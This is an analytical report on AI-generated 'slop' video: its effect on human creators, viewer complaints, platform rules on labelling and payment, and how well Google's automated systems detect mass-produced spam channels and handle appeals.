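The best evidence that AI displaces human creators comes from pictures. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, an economics working paper, covers artists on Pixiv, a site for anime and manga art, before and after the launch of a major image generator. Among artists who didn't adopt AI as a main tool, illustrators uploaded significantly fewer works after the launch, and viewers bookmarked their works less. Comic artists, who must keep a style consistent from panel to panel, were less affected. This difference makes it more likely that competition from AI caused the fall, because a general decline of the site should have affected both groups similarly.

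*Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior* (Fu, 2026) found that artists on the Chinese platform Lofter became less active after it launched its own image generator. Activity rose, at least for a while, on another platform that banned AI art. This result is harder to interpret, because the artists on Lofter may have lost viewers or may have been angry with the company.

There is no comparable evidence for video, only testimony and models. Kelly told 404 Media that other people can now make in a day what takes him six months. They take his audience only if people who fall asleep to AI-made history videos would otherwise have fallen asleep to his.

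Creators can lose income without losing viewers if a platform pays from a fixed fund. Suppose a fund of $1,000 covers a million views of human-made videos, or $1 per thousand. If AI videos add 250,000 views, the rate falls to 80 cents and the human creators lose a total of $200. Something like this happened on TikTok before AI video was common. *After One-Click Video* (2026) reports that one well-known creator's pay dropped from about 5 cents to 2.5 cents per thousand views as more people joined a fixed $200 million fund. YouTube's pool for Shorts grows with advertising, so additional views that bring in more advertisements needn't reduce anyone's pay.

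The same paper simulates a year on a video platform and finds that once AI increases output more than three- to fivefold, recommendations can no longer pick out the good videos. The simulated platform measures quality only by how well videos hold users' attention. A platform that also used other signals might handle a larger increase, so the threshold is not a forecast for real platforms.

Most creators had little income to lose. Research from 2018, which *After One-Click Video* cites, found that the top 3% of YouTube channels got more than 85% of views.

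### What viewers object to

Complaints about slop are mostly not about false information. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, collected 516 posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop" from six Reddit forums, written between January 2023 and October 2025. Li sorted them into themes, which Banks then reviewed. One post could fall under several:

| What people wrote about | Posts and comments |
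|---|---|
| Ugly or distorted pictures | 108 |
| Cruelty, abuse or other immoral scenes | 92 |
| Enjoyment | 68 |
| Who is to blame | 60 |
| Stories that make no sense | 63 |
| Feeds full of repetitive videos | 43 |
| False claims | 39 |
| Lack of a human author | 35 |

Li and Banks conclude that slop is AI-generated content that has built-in flaws, spreads with the help of platforms, and divides audiences. Audience disagreement is an unusual thing to include in a definition, but it fits the posts. A video of a ginger cat whose partner leaves him for a rich white cat got 186.5 million views, and some users said they never skip such videos. Others had pressed "not interested" hundreds of times and still couldn't get rid of them.

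The sample can't show how common either opinion is. "AI slop" is an insult, so a search for it finds people who already dislike the material, while people who enjoy cat dramas have no reason to use the phrase. That makes the 68 posts about enjoyment more striking. For those viewers the time wasn't wasted, or at least no more than with other light entertainment. The complaint about the "not interested" button is more serious, because these viewers have said what they don't want and still get it.

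In the most worrying post in the collection, one of 39 about false claims, a user wrote that their parents had given up prescribed treatment after watching AI-generated advertisements. This is a single anonymous report that nobody can check, but it describes a kind of harm that view counts don't measure.

### Distrust of everything else

Slop may also lower people's opinion of videos that have nothing wrong with them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) reviews experiments on how people react when they learn that AI made something. Across 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, disclosing the use of AI lowered trust. In another experiment, 565 people rated identical paintings lower when they were labelled "AI-generated". People penalize AI-written text when they think that some of what they see comes from AI and some doesn't, which is probably how they see a video feed in 2026.

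These experiments used text and paintings, and they measured how people react to a label, not how months of scrolling past slop affect people's trust in video. The PaperTok test found a similar loss of trust among some viewers of its videos, but it also measured only how they reacted to learning that AI had made them.

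## What do the platforms' rules forbid?

YouTube lets people post videos made with a keyword-to-video pipeline, but it forbids posting large numbers of near-identical ones and won't pay channels whose videos look mass-produced. Its rules don't mention MoneyPrinterTurbo or any other free tool, and most of them also apply to repetitive videos made without AI.

### Four ways to act against a channel

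A platform can label a channel's videos, recommend them less, stop paying for them, or remove the channel. Suppose that somebody plans to post 1,000 stock-clip Shorts at six cents each, that each would get 10,000 views, and that a thousand views earn 10 cents:

| Measure | Advertising income | Profit after costs | What the maker keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $940 | Everything |
| Label | $1,000 | $940 | Everything, unless viewers skip labelled videos |
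| 90% fewer recommendations | $100 | $40 | A tenth of the views |
| Demonetisation | $0 | –$60 | The audience and any outside income |
| Removal | $0 | $0, because the maker can't post | Nothing on that channel |

YouTube's AI labels don't by themselves affect recommendations or payment, so a label hurts a video's maker only if viewers react to it. Honest makers therefore have no financial reason to hide their use of AI, but the labels don't deter spammers either.

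In this example, the platform would have to recommend the videos so much less that they lost 94% of their views before the maker lost money. The new Shorts threshold will change that in February 2027. If the maker posted all 1,000 Shorts within 90 days, the channel would have exactly the 10 million views it needs to keep earning from Shorts, so even a small cut in views would end the payments.

Demonetisation removes the motive for creators who depend on advertising. A creator named Danylenko, whose channel YouTube terminated, told Digiday that low-effort content would gradually disappear once the channels posting it stopped earning. He thought termination was "a bit harsh" and would have preferred demonetisation. But demonetisation doesn't affect people who earn money from supplements or affiliate links, or who want to influence an election.

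Removal ends all of this, at least on that channel. Replacing all 1,000 videos would cost $60, but the audience is worth more. From February, a new channel will need 20 million unpaid views to start earning from Shorts, and at 10 cents per thousand those views would have earned $2,000. Owners of terminated channels aren't allowed to open new ones to get around the ban. If they do, YouTube can close those too and reclaim any revenue it hasn't paid out.

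YouTube is testing a process that could make removal much less damaging to channel owners. *YouTube is testing new fixes for spam violations* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that the platform locks some channels for 30 days instead of terminating them at once. During that time the owner can't upload, but can appeal, fix or delete the offending videos, or delete every video on the channel. Owners who delete everything can keep their subscribers, handle and monetisation status, according to *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank* (Oberoi, 2026). That option is worth most to people whose videos are easiest to replace. Somebody with 1,000 stock-clip Shorts would lose $60 and about ten days of computer time, while an animator would lose years of work.

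### What YouTube removes as spam

YouTube's *Spam Policy* forbids nine practices, including "automated or synthetic mass-production", which means relying on AI or other automation to produce large numbers of videos that differ only slightly. The policy still allows people to try out new tools and post a few variations of a video. As an example of a violation, YouTube describes a channel that uses the same background music and repetitive AI imagery in many videos, each narrated from an AI-generated script.

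A typical MoneyPrinterTurbo channel matches only part of that example. A synthetic voice reads an AI-written script, but the program picks songs at random and the pictures are usually stock footage. These differences are a weak defence, because the example only illustrates a ban that covers automated tools in general.

YouTube doesn't say how similar is too similar or how many videos are too many, so a maker can't know in advance where the limit is. Three versions of the Roman Republic video from the program's batch mode could pass as a few variations, but 300 clearly couldn't. Thirty Shorts about thirty different emperors are somewhere in between, because they share a format but present different facts.

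YouTube's older *Spam, deceptive practices and scams policies* already prohibited "auto-generated content that computers post without regard for quality or viewer experience". YouTube also enforced this rule. PPC Land's *YouTube addresses creator concerns on content moderation and appeals* reports that, after reviewing disputed terminations, YouTube upheld some against channels that had mass-uploaded auto-generated or low-value content.

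Under the newer wording, a violation depends on the volume and similarity of uploads rather than on whether anyone cared about quality. This is probably easier to enforce, because a platform can count and compare uploads more easily than it can find out how much their maker cared. It also seems more lenient toward someone who posts one bad automated video a week.

Other items on the list apply to some people unaffected by demonetisation. For example, YouTube forbids videos made solely to send viewers to outside sites. The policy applies to coordinated networks as well as single channels. YouTube can terminate a channel directly or give it a strike, and three strikes within 90 days can also lead to termination.

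### What YouTube won't pay for

The payment rules are stricter. Matt Halprin, YouTube's vice-president of trust and safety, says these rules decide who can be in the Partner Program, not what can appear on the site, according to Net Influencer's *YouTube’s Trust & Safety Chief Details Three Categories of Content*. A channel can therefore stay up even if it is too repetitive to earn money.

In July 2025 YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" policy "inauthentic content". It defined this as videos that look as if they come from a template, with little or no variation, or that are "easily replicable at scale". PPC Land (2025) reported that a YouTube community manager called the change "a minor update". His examples of mass production included channels with many narrated stories that differ only superficially, and channels with several slideshows that share the same narration. MoneyPrinterTurbo's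 batch mode produces something close to the second example, with the same narration over differently shuffled clips.

Creators didn't find the word "inauthentic" very helpful, Halprin said, so YouTube replaced it with three categories. The categories took effect on 16 July 2026, according to TechRepublic's *YouTube Tightens Monetization Rules for AI-Generated and Low-Quality Content* (2026).

| Category | Examples that can't earn money | What can still earn money |
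|---|---|---|
| Generic or repetitive content | Slideshows with little narrative; the same plot with the same outcome; AI videos from generic templates without the creator's own perspective | A standard opening and ending around different content; a series with recurring characters and new stories |
| Unsatisfying or off-putting content | Animals in exaggerated danger again and again; unrelated AI clips joined together to shock; fake celebrity deaths | A coherent story; a personal version of a trend; AI pictures of a character the creator invented |
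| AI personas on sensitive topics | An AI "doctor" recommending remedies; AI podcast hosts giving investment tips | AI personas on other subjects |

A spokesperson told Tubefilter (2026), in *YouTube clarifies that creators can't monetize "generic or repetitive content"*, that this was not a new policy and that the rules for payment hadn't changed. But the wording did change, and the change matters for keyword-to-video channels. Under YouTube's 2025 text, a channel could earn money if the average viewer could clearly tell that its videos differed, a rule that the maker of thirty Shorts about thirty emperors could have relied on. The current text omits that sentence. It still requires the substance of each video to be "materially varied", and adds that each must have creative, educational or other value, so under the written rules a new topic is no longer enough.

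YouTube judges the channel as a whole, so the Roman Republic video wouldn't cause trouble by itself, but a channel with 300 such videos would be at serious risk. A generic script over loosely matched clips looks very much like a template without the creator's own perspective, though the owner could argue that each video teaches some history.

YouTube explicitly allows automated tools and templates if the finished video shows the maker's "creative vision" and has educational or entertainment value. Makers may also use AI to edit a script. A maker who corrects the script, adds an argument and replaces the autumn leaves would have a much stronger case under this rule, but doing that work makes spam unprofitable.

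A separate policy on reused content bars payment to channels that only read out text from other websites, which would apply to many videos made with RedditVideoMakerBot. A script written by a language model is new text, so it avoids this problem. Channels that use someone else's footage can generally be paid if they add a storyline and commentary, but permission to use the footage isn't enough.

The rule on personas is less clear for faceless channels. It covers content that "presents itself as a human expert" giving advice on subjects such as health, law, money or politics. That surely includes a synthetic voice that introduces itself as a cardiologist, but it might not include an anonymous one reading out facts about vitamins, although the advice could be just as bad.

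A channel can also lose its payments for false news, because the second category includes deceptive "imagery or narratives". A story about Walmart leaving California could fall under it even if every clip is real. The rule affects only payments, though.

YouTube holds children's channels to extra standards. It can suspend a channel from the Partner Program for focusing on low-quality children's videos, such as those that promise to teach colours but get them wrong, or that tell stories that make no sense. YouTube says such confusing videos are often mass-produced or automatically generated.

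A suspended channel has 21 days to appeal and can apply again after 90. Meanwhile it can go on posting and building an audience.

YouTube's rule for music is much stricter. On 4 December 2026 it announced that it would exclude fully AI-generated tracks from its music subscription payouts (Diab (2026), in *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). The exclusion applies regardless of a track's quality, whereas a fully AI-generated video can still earn money if it is original enough. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, expects questions about which tracks YouTube will exclude, since many musicians use AI for only part of a track.

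### Does the Roman Republic video need an AI label?

YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to declare AI content that makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't, alters footage of a real event or place, or shows a realistic scene that never occurred. They must also declare AI-made music if it is the main focus of the video.

The stock-clip version of the Roman video does none of these things. Its clips are real footage, and YouTube exempts AI-written scripts and captions as production assistance. Only the voice is in doubt, because YouTube exempts people who clone their own voice but doesn't list generic synthetic voices as either exempt or requiring disclosure.

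Earlier versions of the rule were somewhat broader about voices. When YouTube introduced it in 2024, one example was "synthetically generating a person's voice to narrate a video", according to 9to5Google. YouTube listed that example under the likeness of a realistic person, so it probably referred to imitation, not stock voices. A later version, YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, listed cloning someone else's voice for a voiceover. The current list omits that example, though the rule about real people should still cover a recognisable voice.

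Small changes to the video would change the answer:

| Version of the video | Label required on YouTube? |
|---|---|
| AI script, generic synthetic voice, stock clips | Apparently not |
| The same, in the maker's own cloned voice | No |
| The same, in a famous historian's cloned voice | Yes, if the historian never said those words |
| Photorealistic AI scene of the senate | Yes |
| Cartoon of the senate | No |
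| AI-made background music | Apparently not, unless the music is the main focus |

The label indicates how the pictures and sound were made, not whether the video is accurate. A false report that Walmart is closing its stores needs no label if it consists of a generic voice over real footage of shoppers, but an accurate reconstruction of the senate needs one.

In May 2026 YouTube made its AI labels easier to see by moving them to just below the player for long videos and onto the picture for Shorts (*Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, 2026). It also began adding labels itself when it detects significant photorealistic AI content that the creator hasn't declared. If creators repeatedly fail to declare such content, YouTube can remove their videos or drop them from the Partner Program. None of this affects videos made from stock clips, because their pictures aren't AI-made.

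### TikTok, Meta and Douyin

Other platforms have similar rules, with some important differences. Except for YouTube's, the versions below date from 2021 to 2025, and the companies may have revised them since.

| Platform | AI content that needs a label | Originality and payment |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Realistic scenes, real people, music as the main focus | No payment for generic, off-putting or certain AI-persona channels |
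| TikTok | Realistic images, audio and video | Creator Rewards Program pays for original videos longer than a minute |
| Meta (Facebook and Instagram) | Photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio | Facebook accounts that keep reposting others' work lose payments for a time, and reach |
| Douyin | AI-generated content in general | A 2021 programme paid for original widescreen videos of at least a minute |

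TikTok and Meta both mention audio in their labelling rules, so on a plain reading a lifelike synthetic narrator would need a label on either platform, even over real footage. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, went further in May 2023, telling people to label AI-generated content prominently, whether or not it looked realistic, and to register virtual presenters under a real name. Chinese law has since made labels compulsory.

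Under the originality rule that Meta announced for Facebook in July 2025, an account that repeatedly reuses other people's videos, photos or text without meaningful changes loses payments for a period, and Facebook shows everything it posts to fewer people. Together, these penalties should work better against spam than either would alone, because they reduce income from outside Facebook as well as advertising revenue. But the rule is aimed at copying, so a pipeline that writes a new script for every video and uses licensed clips isn't an obvious target.

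The 56-second Roman video falls just short of the minimum length for TikTok's Creator Rewards Program, but its maker could lengthen it by asking the language model for another paragraph.

### Showing people less of it

YouTube has promised to make low-quality AI videos less visible, though it hasn't explained exactly how. In his January letter, *From the CEO* (2026), YouTube's Neal Mohan wrote that the company was building on its existing systems against spam and clickbait to "reduce the spread of low quality AI content". He set no target or deadline and didn't define low quality.

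He did give a reason for caution, writing that YouTube has learned not to impose preconceived ideas on creators because some trends that once looked odd, such as watching other people play video games, are now hugely popular. The point is fair, and some viewers do enjoy the cat dramas that others call slop. It also suits YouTube, which earns money from these videos whether or not they are slop. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that YouTube has since tested surveys that ask viewers to flag AI slop. These would at least base the judgement on what viewers think.

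Another approach is to let each viewer decide. In November 2025 TikTok announced a slider that reduces AI-generated content without blocking it. The slider is in the "Manage Topics" settings, where people could already ask for more or less dance, sport or food. It can work only on videos that TikTok recognises as AI-made, so a stock-clip video with a synthetic voice might well be unaffected.

YouTube has no equivalent, according to *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (Oisin, 2026). Oisin suggests paying for Premium, which removes AI-generated advertisements along with all the others, or limiting the time spent on Shorts. Mohan's letter promised parents a similar timer, which they can set to zero, for their children's accounts. Neither the subscription nor the timer separates AI videos from human ones, so setting the timer to zero also blocks every good Short. Among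 other sites, some have filters and some have only laborious workarounds, according to *You can block AI slop and spam on these social media platforms* (Egbon, 2026).

### Platforms that promote their own AI tools

The companies that write these rules also want people to make more AI video. In the letter that promised action on slop, Mohan said that more than a million channels a day had used YouTube's AI creation tools in December 2025. He also announced a tool that lets people make Shorts with AI versions of themselves. eWeek's *YouTube CEO Says Cutting ‘AI Slop’ Is a 2026 Priority* (2026) pointed out the irony. Google, which owns YouTube, also charges by the second for video generated with Veo. TikTok introduced AI Alive, which turns photographs into videos, in May 2025, and Meta launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated videos, that September.

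Halprin replies that the tools aren't the problem. In remarks quoted by TechRepublic, he said AI can help people make more good videos, but "it also enables stuff that’s kind of content farming", which YouTube doesn't want to pay for. The payment rules likewise apply to repetitive videos whether people made them with AI, conventional computer graphics or neither.

YouTube also has a commercial reason to limit slop. It competes with television for advertising, and advertisers care about what appears next to their brands, as The Desk's *YouTube clamps down on low-quality, artificial intelligence-generated videos* (2026) explains. But this gives it more reason to protect the videos advertisers notice than to clean up the rest. YouTube can also keep running advertisements on a channel it has demonetised, and earn money from them.

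YouTube is stricter about labelling videos made with its own AI tools than those made with most others. Creators can usually remove an automatic AI label that they think is wrong, but not if the video was made with YouTube's own tools or has provenance metadata showing that it is fully AI-generated. Outsiders can't check whether the same is true of payments, because YouTube hasn't disclosed how many of the channels it demonetises used its own AI tools.

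## Can platforms find mass-produced channels without hitting honest ones?

Platforms can find many mass-produced channels by comparing accounts instead of videos, but they also remove some honest ones, and outsiders can't tell how many. The most detailed public evidence is a 2026 paper by Google researchers about a system that evaluates groups of related channels together. It covers AI-made spam in general and doesn't mention MoneyPrinterTurbo or the other free tools.

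### Why matching copies fails

The older way to catch bulk uploads is to look for copies. A platform computes a hash for each file, a short code that works like a fingerprint, and compares it with the hashes of known files. Changing a single pixel changes an ordinary hash completely, so platforms also use perceptual hashes, which stay similar when somebody crops or recompresses a video. Perceptual hashes work well against people who repost other people's clips.

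Methods that look for matching files don't work when every video is new. Suppose somebody gives a keyword-to-video pipeline the same question about the Roman Republic on Monday and Tuesday. On Tuesday the language model words the script differently, which changes the narration, and the program shuffles the clips into another order. The two files don't match, even though viewers get much the same video.

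A looser standard might catch the pair, but it would also catch unrelated channels. Many people may have downloaded the same Pexels clip of the Colosseum, so sharing it shows only that they use the same library.

A platform has more evidence when it compares groups of accounts than when it looks at one channel alone. An energetic person could run a channel that posts every three hours, but if thirty channels post at the same moments, with scripts built the same way, a single operator is a much more likely explanation. DFRLab's investigators used this kind of reasoning by hand to link the 26 war-news channels. Judging a group at once also takes less computing than scanning every video separately.

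YouTube already removes spam mostly by taking down whole channels. In one quarter before the spring of 2025, it removed 4.2 million channels for spam, misleading content and scams, but only 93,546 individual videos for the same reasons, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*.

### How Google's system decides

*Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, by Mathur, Liu and colleagues, presents the Scalable Cluster Termination System (S-CTS), which starts with two detectors.

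One method uses Google's internal data on technical infrastructure and behaviour to find channels that the same person or automated script probably controls. The other looks for synthetic patterns in what the channels post, such as video scripts that follow a common template.

A group becomes a suspect only if both detectors flag it. A family with three ordinary channels might trigger only the account detector, and a hobbyist with a single channel of AI videos might trigger only the content detector. Mathur and colleagues say that requiring both protects individual creators who experiment with new tools. It also means that someone who posts a thousand Shorts on one channel isn't the system's main target.

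A language model then rates the suspected channels in two stages. The first stage condenses the pictures, sound, transcripts and posting habits into short written summaries. In the second, the model reads these summaries and judges the channel as a whole. Because it doesn't search individual pixels for signs of AI, this method should help with videos that combine stock clips with templated scripts.

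The system automatically acts against channels that are rated above a high threshold and stops reviewing those that look clearly authentic. It sends the unclear cases to human reviewers.

Google adapts the language model (the paper's example is Gemini 2.0 Flash) in two ways that take fairly little computation. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small addition to it. Suppose, for illustration, that one part of a model is a table of 4,000 by 4,000 numbers. Full retraining would adjust all 16 million of them. LoRA could instead train two narrow tables, 4,000 by 8 and 8 by 4,000, which multiply together into a table of the original size. Together they contain 64,000 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Automatic prompt optimization changes the model's written instructions instead, by trying different wordings and keeping those that work best.

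Both methods need far fewer labelled examples than full retraining, so Google can respond faster when spammers adopt a new video generation model. But Mathur and colleagues admit they had too few labelled examples to say much about how the system handles the newest models.

### What 95% precision and 83% recall mean

The paper has results for three kinds of content:

| Content | Automatic decision | Precision | Recall |
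|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic-voice narratives | Violates the rules | 95% | 83% |
| Synthetic-voice narratives | Approved | 93% | 95% |
| AI-made sexual content | Violates the rules | 95% | 68% |
| AI-made sexual content | Approved | 88% | 95% |
| Shocking or gory videos (child safety) | Approved | 72% | 95% |

Recall is the share of rule-breaking channels that the system catches. At 83% recall, it marks 83 out of 100 rule-breaking channels with synthetic-voice narratives and misses 17. Precision is the share of marked channels that deserve it. If precision is 95%, the system marks about 87 channels in total (83 ÷ 0.95), including about four honest ones.

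Not all of the 17 escape, because some go to a reviewer. Suppose the test also includes 100 honest channels, and the figures for both decisions come from this same test:

| | Marked automatically | Approved automatically | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 channels that break the rules | 83 | 7 | 10 |
| 100 honest channels | 4 | 95 | 1 |

People would then have to check only 11 of the 200 channels. The four honest channels in the first column are the serious mistakes, because the system acts against them before anyone has checked them.

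The result for shocking videos is worse. At 72% precision, 28 of every 100 channels that the system approves break the rules. The table has no figures for automatic action against them.

Precision also depends on how many honest channels the system examines. At the same error rates, it would mark 83 of 100 violators and about 440 of 10,000 honest channels, and its precision would fall to 16%. This is a strong reason to rate only groups that already look suspicious.

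The 95% figure may be too high even for suspicious groups. The results table is labelled as training results, and Mathur and colleagues don't say how many channels there were or whether the model had already seen them. Their example of a synthetic-voice narrative is "racy stories", so the system may have been detecting sexual themes as much as mass production. Thirty Shorts, each about a different Roman emperor, would probably be harder to classify.

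### Three versions of one paper

Google has published at least three versions of this work under the same title, with different authors and numbers. They include the full paper, a deployment abstract by Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026), and an evaluation abstract by Liu, Tan and Liu (2026).

| | Full paper | Deployment abstract | Evaluation abstract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of the system | Designed for video platforms | In use at "a major Online Video Platform" | Designed for video platforms |
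| Action against groups | Terminates them | Terminates them | Sorts them ("triage") |
| Scale | No channel counts | 50,000 clusters with 130,000 channels in six months | 16,250 candidate channels a week |
| Errors | Under 1% of decisions overturned | No figure | False positive rate below 0.05% |
| Human work saved | Reviews take half as long | About 83 hours, half of all reviews | Over 1,100 hours a week |

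It isn't clear which abstract is newer or why only one includes the terminations. The difference matters because removing 130,000 channels affects real people, which doing well on an evaluation dataset may not.

None of the versions names the platform. The newsletter writer Jim Louderback sees a "near-zero chance" that it isn't YouTube, because the authors work for Google and the signals fit YouTube (Louderback, in *The Slop Purge Has Arrived*). The inference is reasonable, but Outlook Respawn's *Google AI Spam System Terminated 130K Channels in Six Months* (2026) reports that Google hasn't confirmed it.

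If the platform is YouTube, S-CTS's 130,000 channels would account for about 1% of six months' removals at the pace of July to September 2025. YouTube removed 7,456,811 channels in that quarter and attributed the sharp increase to financial scams, according to the website Clownfish TV. Comparisons with earlier quarters are unreliable because YouTube began counting each channel only once in spring 2025, however many rules it broke (Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*).

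The clusters are also surprisingly small, averaging 2.6 channels, a tenth the size of the network that DFRLab found. Some clusters could be much larger, since 49,000 pairs and 1,000 networks of 32 channels would produce the same totals. But in any such mixture, most clusters contain only two or three channels, and plenty of honest people have that many.

The false positive rate in the evaluation abstract is the share of honest channels that the system wrongly marks. Even if all 16,250 weekly candidates were honest, a rate of 0.05% would mean only about eight mistakes a week.

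That looks much better than the four in 100 calculated above, and the two results are hard to reconcile. If 95% precision, 83% recall and a false positive rate of 0.05% all came from one test, only about 1% of the candidates could be breaking the rules, which would be oddly low for a list of suspects. More likely, the 0.05% describes the complete system, including the search for related accounts, while the 95% describes only the language model's rating.

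The workload figures in the evaluation abstract are at least consistent with each other. The system routes 74% of the candidates automatically, or about 12,000 channels a week. If this accounts for the 1,100 hours saved, a reviewer would otherwise spend about five and a half minutes on each channel. In that time, a reviewer could watch several Shorts but could not look through a channel with 300 of them.

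### Why few overturned decisions don't prove few errors

Mathur and colleagues treat the overturn rate of under 1% as evidence that the system works. But a platform usually overturns a wrong decision only after somebody appeals and wins:

share overturned = share wrong × share of wrongly removed owners who appeal × share of those appeals that succeed.

Suppose 5% of removals are wrong, 40% of the wrongly removed owners appeal, and 40% of their appeals succeed. The platform then overturns 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.8%, of its removals, so its overturn rate is far below its 5% error rate.

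The same overturn rate could also mean that nearly all the removals were right. A harsher appeals process would lower the rate and make the removals look more accurate.

Louderback makes a similar argument, calculating that 1% of 50,000 clusters is still about 500 and noting that this excludes studios that never appealed or that appealed and lost. Fstoppers' *How a Google Machine Terminated 130,000 AI Slop YouTube Channels* repeats the calculation and adds that a successful appeal doesn't restore the views and momentum lost in the meantime. The figure of 500 is rough because it combines the count from the deployment abstract with the rate from the full paper, which doesn't specify what the 1% is a share of.

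To measure its mistakes, a platform could ask independent reviewers to judge a random sample of 400 removed channels, including those whose owners never appealed, without telling the reviewers why each channel was removed. If they found 20 mistakes, the error rate would be 5%, give or take about two percentage points. A second sample, of channels the platform had approved, would show how much spam it misses.

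### Sixteen channels from a public list

Outsiders can check far fewer removals. In January 2026 Kapwing looked again at the 100 most-subscribed AI slop channels listed in its November study and found that 16 were gone or empty. Eleven had disappeared and five still existed but had no videos, according to Net Influencer.

Together, the 16 channels had 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views. Kapwing put their combined earnings at about $9.8 million a year, again using Social Blade's rough estimates. Tubefilter's *YouTube has banned some slop channels* (2026) relays a count of at least 18 channels that were deleted or had their videos hidden. One of them, CuentosFacianantes, had drawn more than 1.2 billion views with what Kapwing called low-quality videos based on the cartoon *Dragon Ball*.

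IBTimes UK's *Is YouTube Finally Cracking Down on AI?* called this one of YouTube's largest single enforcement actions against low-quality automated material. That may be true by audience size, but the number of channels was tiny compared with the millions YouTube removes in a quarter.

It's also weak evidence that YouTube's detectors work, because Kapwing had published the list two months earlier and YouTube's staff could have found the channels there. The Express Tribune's *YouTube cracks down, deletes 4.7b views of AI spam videos* (2026) interprets the empty channels as a sign that YouTube removed particular content, but the channels' owners could have deleted the videos themselves. Nothing connects the 16 channels with S-CTS.

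YouTube didn't necessarily fail to detect the other 84 channels, since Kapwing's definition of slop differs from YouTube's definition of spam. Palazon reports in *YouTube gets tough on "AI slop"* that Bandar Apna Dost, the monkey channel, still had over 400 videos online. Its estimated revenue of $4.25 million a year equaled 43% of the total for the 16 missing channels.

A later case also began with a list from outsiders. In September 2026 YouTube terminated 20 channels after Semafor's investigation of paid presenters. Semafor's article had named 13 of the channels, and YouTube found the other seven itself and described them as related.

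### Honest channels that look like a network

Shared production methods can make an honest publisher look like a spammer. Louderback says podcast networks, children's media companies and businesses that translate videos are at risk because they often use the same templates, schedules and equipment for many channels.

A charity might put its talk about vaccination on ten channels, one for each language. The channels would have the same translated script, similar synthetic voices and a common upload time. They would be a coordinated network in every technical sense, but they would also be useful. A reviewer could probably tell them from spam, but the charity might not get a reviewer if its score was high enough for automatic action.

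Free software creates a further risk because unrelated people use the same program. A teacher and a spammer who both use MoneyPrinterTurbo start with the same script instructions, five-second shots and folder of songs. Mathur and colleagues want to find accounts that probably share either an owner or a "generative API or script". They don't explain how the system distinguishes strangers using the same popular tool from one person with many accounts.

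In *The Synthetic Gap*, Mathur, Zhao and colleagues at Google write that signals of coordination between accounts often miss cases. They describe an additional system, SAFE, in which several AI agents investigate a suspicious group much as a human analyst would. One examines the connections between channels, another their behaviour and a third their content, and a fourth reaches a verdict.

SAFE also looks for videos that break the "spirit" of a policy without breaking its wording. That could help against spammers who keep their videos just inside the rules, but it is harder on honest creators, who can't check their videos against a standard that isn't written down. Mathur, Zhao and colleagues report that SAFE speeds up investigations but give no figures for its accuracy, which they plan to measure by how often it agrees with a human analyst.

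Wrongly linking an honest channel to a banned one can get it removed. When YouTube terminates a channel, the owner's ban also covers their other existing channels and any channel in which they appear repeatedly or prominently (YouTube's *Channel or account terminations*). Search Engine Journal's *YouTube AI Enforcement Questioned As Channels Get Restored* reports that the technology YouTuber Enderman, who had 350,000 subscribers, said an automated system had removed his channel after linking it to an unrelated banned account. If he is right, his channel could be removed without anyone finding a problem with his videos.

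### Faceless creators

Constantin reported in June 2026 that people who make their own videos but never appear in them say YouTube's campaign against slop has reduced their recommendations, because the platform now favours presenters who appear on camera. Someone who researches a battle, draws the maps and narrates them in her own voice could lose viewers because her videos look like automated ones.

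The complaints are plausible but hard to verify. A channel's views can fall because of a new rule, a new competitor or a slow month. To separate these causes, a researcher would need to compare similar channels with and without presenters, before and after a known change, and YouTube has the records to do this.

A visible face is also a poor test of whether a video is mass-produced. A rule that favours videos with a visible face would help the paid presenters in Semafor's investigation and hurt the woman with the battle maps.

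### Asking the viewers

On 17 March 2026 YouTube began showing some viewers the question "Does this feel like AI slop?", with answers ranging from "not at all" to "extremely". The question sometimes replaced one about whether a video was relevant to a search, according to The Daily Dot's *YouTube’s new prompt asking “does this feel like AI slop?” raises questions* (2026). Digital Watch's *YouTube enlists users to rate videos as AI slop* describes the survey as a third layer of detection.

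Viewers may notice problems that software misses, such as a story that makes no sense. But the question combines two judgements, whether AI made the video and whether the video is bad. Viewers who enjoyed an obviously AI-made cat drama, or disliked a badly made human video, have no clear answer to give.

Even viewers who are fairly good at spotting slop would flag many honest videos. Suppose 20 of 100 videos are slop, and viewers flag 80% of those and 10% of the others. They would flag 16 slop videos and 8 honest ones, so a third of the flagged videos would be honest.

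Collecting more answers would reduce random errors, but not prejudices viewers share. If most people associate synthetic voices with slop, a thousand viewers will still give a low rating to a careful video by someone who can't record their own speech.

Some users suspected that YouTube had another purpose, to get free labels for training Google's own AI. The Daily Dot quotes a complaint about "unpaid AI trainers", and Constantin reports similar concerns about Google's video generation models. Such ratings could be useful for training, but that doesn't show that Google uses them that way.

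### What an appeal can fix

The owner of a terminated channel gets one appeal and has a year to submit it. According to PPC Land, YouTube explained in November 2025 that further appeals after a rejection receive only an automated reply. Creators can also appeal strikes (Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs*). A fall in recommendations is neither a strike nor a termination, so a faceless creator who only loses viewers has no decision to appeal.

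Because creators get only one appeal, it matters whether a person reads it. Several creators reported rejections within minutes. One wrote that YouTube had rejected an appeal in five minutes, while another post complained that an animation channel with 650,000 subscribers had waited almost 30 days without a human response, according to Esports News UK's *Lazy AI moderation is destroying YouTubers’ livelihoods after 12m+ accounts deleted*. A quick answer doesn't prove that software wrote it, since the evaluation abstract implies that human reviews take about that long. But nobody can assess years of videos in five minutes, and a reviewer would have even less time if the appeal first waited in a queue.

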